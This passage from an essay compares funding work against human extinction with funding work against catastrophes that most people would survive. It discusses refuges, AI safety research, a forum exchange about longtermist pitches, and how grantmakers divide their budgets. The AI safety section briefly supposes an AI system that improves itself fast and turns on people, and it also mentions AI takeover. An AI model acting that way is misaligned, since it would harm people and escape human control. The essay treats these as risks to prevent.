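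Refuges are a public good in the economist's sense, since nobody can exclude future generations from the benefits. Many people may be willing to contribute only if others do, which is a reason to fund refuges through taxes rather than charity. Tying the budget to what citizens would pay also limits the cost, since few voters would fund underground colonies whose residents were permanently isolated.

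### AI safety research

Research on keeping advanced AI under control mainly protects against extinction and other existential catastrophes. It may also save many people alive today, because forecasters expect an unusually large share of AI catastrophes to kill nearly everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a system that improves itself unexpectedly fast and turns on people. There would be little time to respond and few safe places to hide, so protection would depend almost entirely on prevention.

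Some other AI safety work, like pandemic prevention, helps against both outcomes. For example, safeguards that stop an AI system from helping a terrorist make a pathogen could prevent a catastrophe of any size. Work to prevent an AI takeover that most people would survive would save far fewer lives, though people who care only about the present generation might still fund it to avoid losing their freedom.

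These benefits depend on whether the research works. A commenter on Nanda's post about simplifying effective altruist pitches pointed out that people in the field disagree about whether most of its research lowers the risk, and that careless work on AI or pathogens could make things worse. A funder who cannot tell useful safety research from harmful work may do more against both outcomes by paying for respirators.

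### Whether the overlap is large enough

In the same discussion, another commenter asked Nanda what would happen if people recruited by the simplified pitch worked on pandemics that kill billions without permanently derailing civilisation. Nanda was "pretty fine with that". The commenter replied that this might waste most of those people's potential, depending on whether longtermism is true.

Nanda mostly conceded the point, but guessed that work on major disasters in general is "maybe only 3-30x" less efficient at reducing existential risk than work aimed directly at it. Preventing natural pandemics probably helps prevent engineered ones, and fixing today's AI systems probably helps make later ones safe. A biological catastrophe would also destabilise the world and make other risks harder to manage. Nanda added that people should often doubt their theories about how to prevent only the very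 worst disasters, so a broader range of projects is safer in case some are wrong.

The forecasts from the 2022 tournament allow a rough comparison between work on natural pandemics and work on engineered ones. Suppose one project cuts the risk of extinction from natural pandemics by a tenth, and another does the same for engineered pandemics. If neither has any other effect, the second reduces the total risk of extinction 100 times as much as the first on the biorisk experts' figures, and about 6 times as much on the superforecasters'. If the first project also cuts the engineered risk by a hundredth, a tenth as much as the second does, these ratios fall to about 9 and under 4.

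Both results are within Nanda's range, but the size of the spillover is an assumption. A project that has a tenth of the specialised project's effect on the main risk is at most 10 times less efficient. Guessing 3 to 30 therefore means assuming that general work achieves between a third and a thirtieth of what specialised work does.

The range looks too optimistic for nuclear war. On Ord's figures, cutting the risk from AI by a tenth reduces existential risk 100 times as much as cutting the risk of a full-scale nuclear war by a tenth. If such a war would destroy 5–10% of humanity's long-term potential, as Sandberg estimates, the ratio is still 20 to 40.

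The commenter replied that even a tenfold gap is a strong reason to keep teaching longtermism. If a week of reading could persuade people to switch to work that achieved 10 times as much, few other weeks in an introductory course would be as valuable. Nanda agreed, at least from a longtermist's point of view. By the end, they mostly agreed that courses should cover existential risk before longtermism and make clear that people can work on existential risk without accepting longtermism.

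The reply is convincing for anyone who cares mainly about existential risk, since a tenfold gap means that it takes ten people on the general project to achieve what one could on the specialised project. But this comparison leaves out the other lives the general project saves. Take the illustrative risks of 1% for extinction and 10% for a catastrophe that kills half the population, and suppose one project cuts the first risk by a tenth and another cuts the second by a tenth. The second project also reduces extinction risk, but only by a third to a thirtieth as much as the first. If survivors would recover, the two projects do equal good at a value of *M* between about 4 and 6.5, depending on how much the second reduces extinction risk.

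Nanda's view implies an *M* of at least 4 for a collapse that kills half of humanity. This is close to the point where the two projects are equally good, so it makes sense for Nanda to be relaxed about people choosing either. If *M* is 100 and the gap is tenfold, the project aimed at extinction does nearly 7 times as much good as the other.

### How funders draw the line

Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) defined global catastrophic risks as ones that could worsen "the very long-term trajectory of humanity", with outcomes ranging from a dramatic slowdown in rising living standards to extinction. The definition set no minimum number of deaths, and a catastrophe that killed half the population would count only if it had lasting effects. Open Philanthropy added that smaller risks might still suit philanthropy if governments and companies had too little reason to address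 them.

A later description, reproduced in Grantable's *Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking*, put more emphasis on people alive at the time. Open Philanthropy tended to judge these grants by how much they reduced the chance of an event that "endangers billions of people", which includes the death of half of humanity. The current definition, in Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, covers severe or irreversible harm to people on a global scale, such as a pandemic that collapses the world economy.

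Coefficient Giving focuses mainly on AI and biotechnology, a narrower set of hazards than any of these definitions covers. Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* reports just over $260 million in grants since that work began, five years before COVID-19, and describes the stakes as both millions of lives and human extinction. Coefficient Giving's fund for work that applies to several risks, such as research fellowships and career support, has given more than $400 million.

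Coefficient Giving also spends heavily on people alive now. It announced its largest grant ever, $276 million with GiveWell, for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It has also raised its 2026 support for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, in what it calls a one-off surge. In principle it tries to divide money so that the last dollar does about as much good in each fund, but it acknowledges that some budget decisions are choices between worldviews. Splitting its budget lets it act despite disagreement about *M*, and donors unsure of their own values could do the same.

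Several smaller funders changed what they support in 2026. EA Funds, for example, closed its Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million since 2017, and opened a fund for AI. For now, the new fund supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where that work overlaps with AI. EA Funds says it sees fewer opportunities in those fields and has little expertise in them, so the decision is weak evidence about how it values future generations.

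Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, also closed a fund that covered AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Its *Emerging Challenges Fund* explains that running a public fund well takes sustained attention, and that Longview is better placed to advise large donors. Longview still works on nuclear risk. According to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, it entered 2026 with six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear weapons, and had helped launch a $10 million group to revive nuclear philanthropy.

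These funders divide their work by hazard rather than death toll, but the choice of hazard partly determines which outcome they help prevent. A donor who gives only to AI safety mostly helps prevent extinction and other existential catastrophes, while one who gives only to nuclear policy mostly helps prevent smaller catastrophes.

*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* describes how Giving What We Can, which advises ordinary donors, handled this choice. Its fund had relied on the two funds that closed. It approached eight possible replacements, and only Longview's nuclear weapons fund was ready for evaluation in 2026. Even if that fund passes, Giving What We Can does not expect to put the whole balance for the last quarter of the year into nuclear work, because its donors have different worldviews and nuclear policy is only one way to reduce catastrophic risk.
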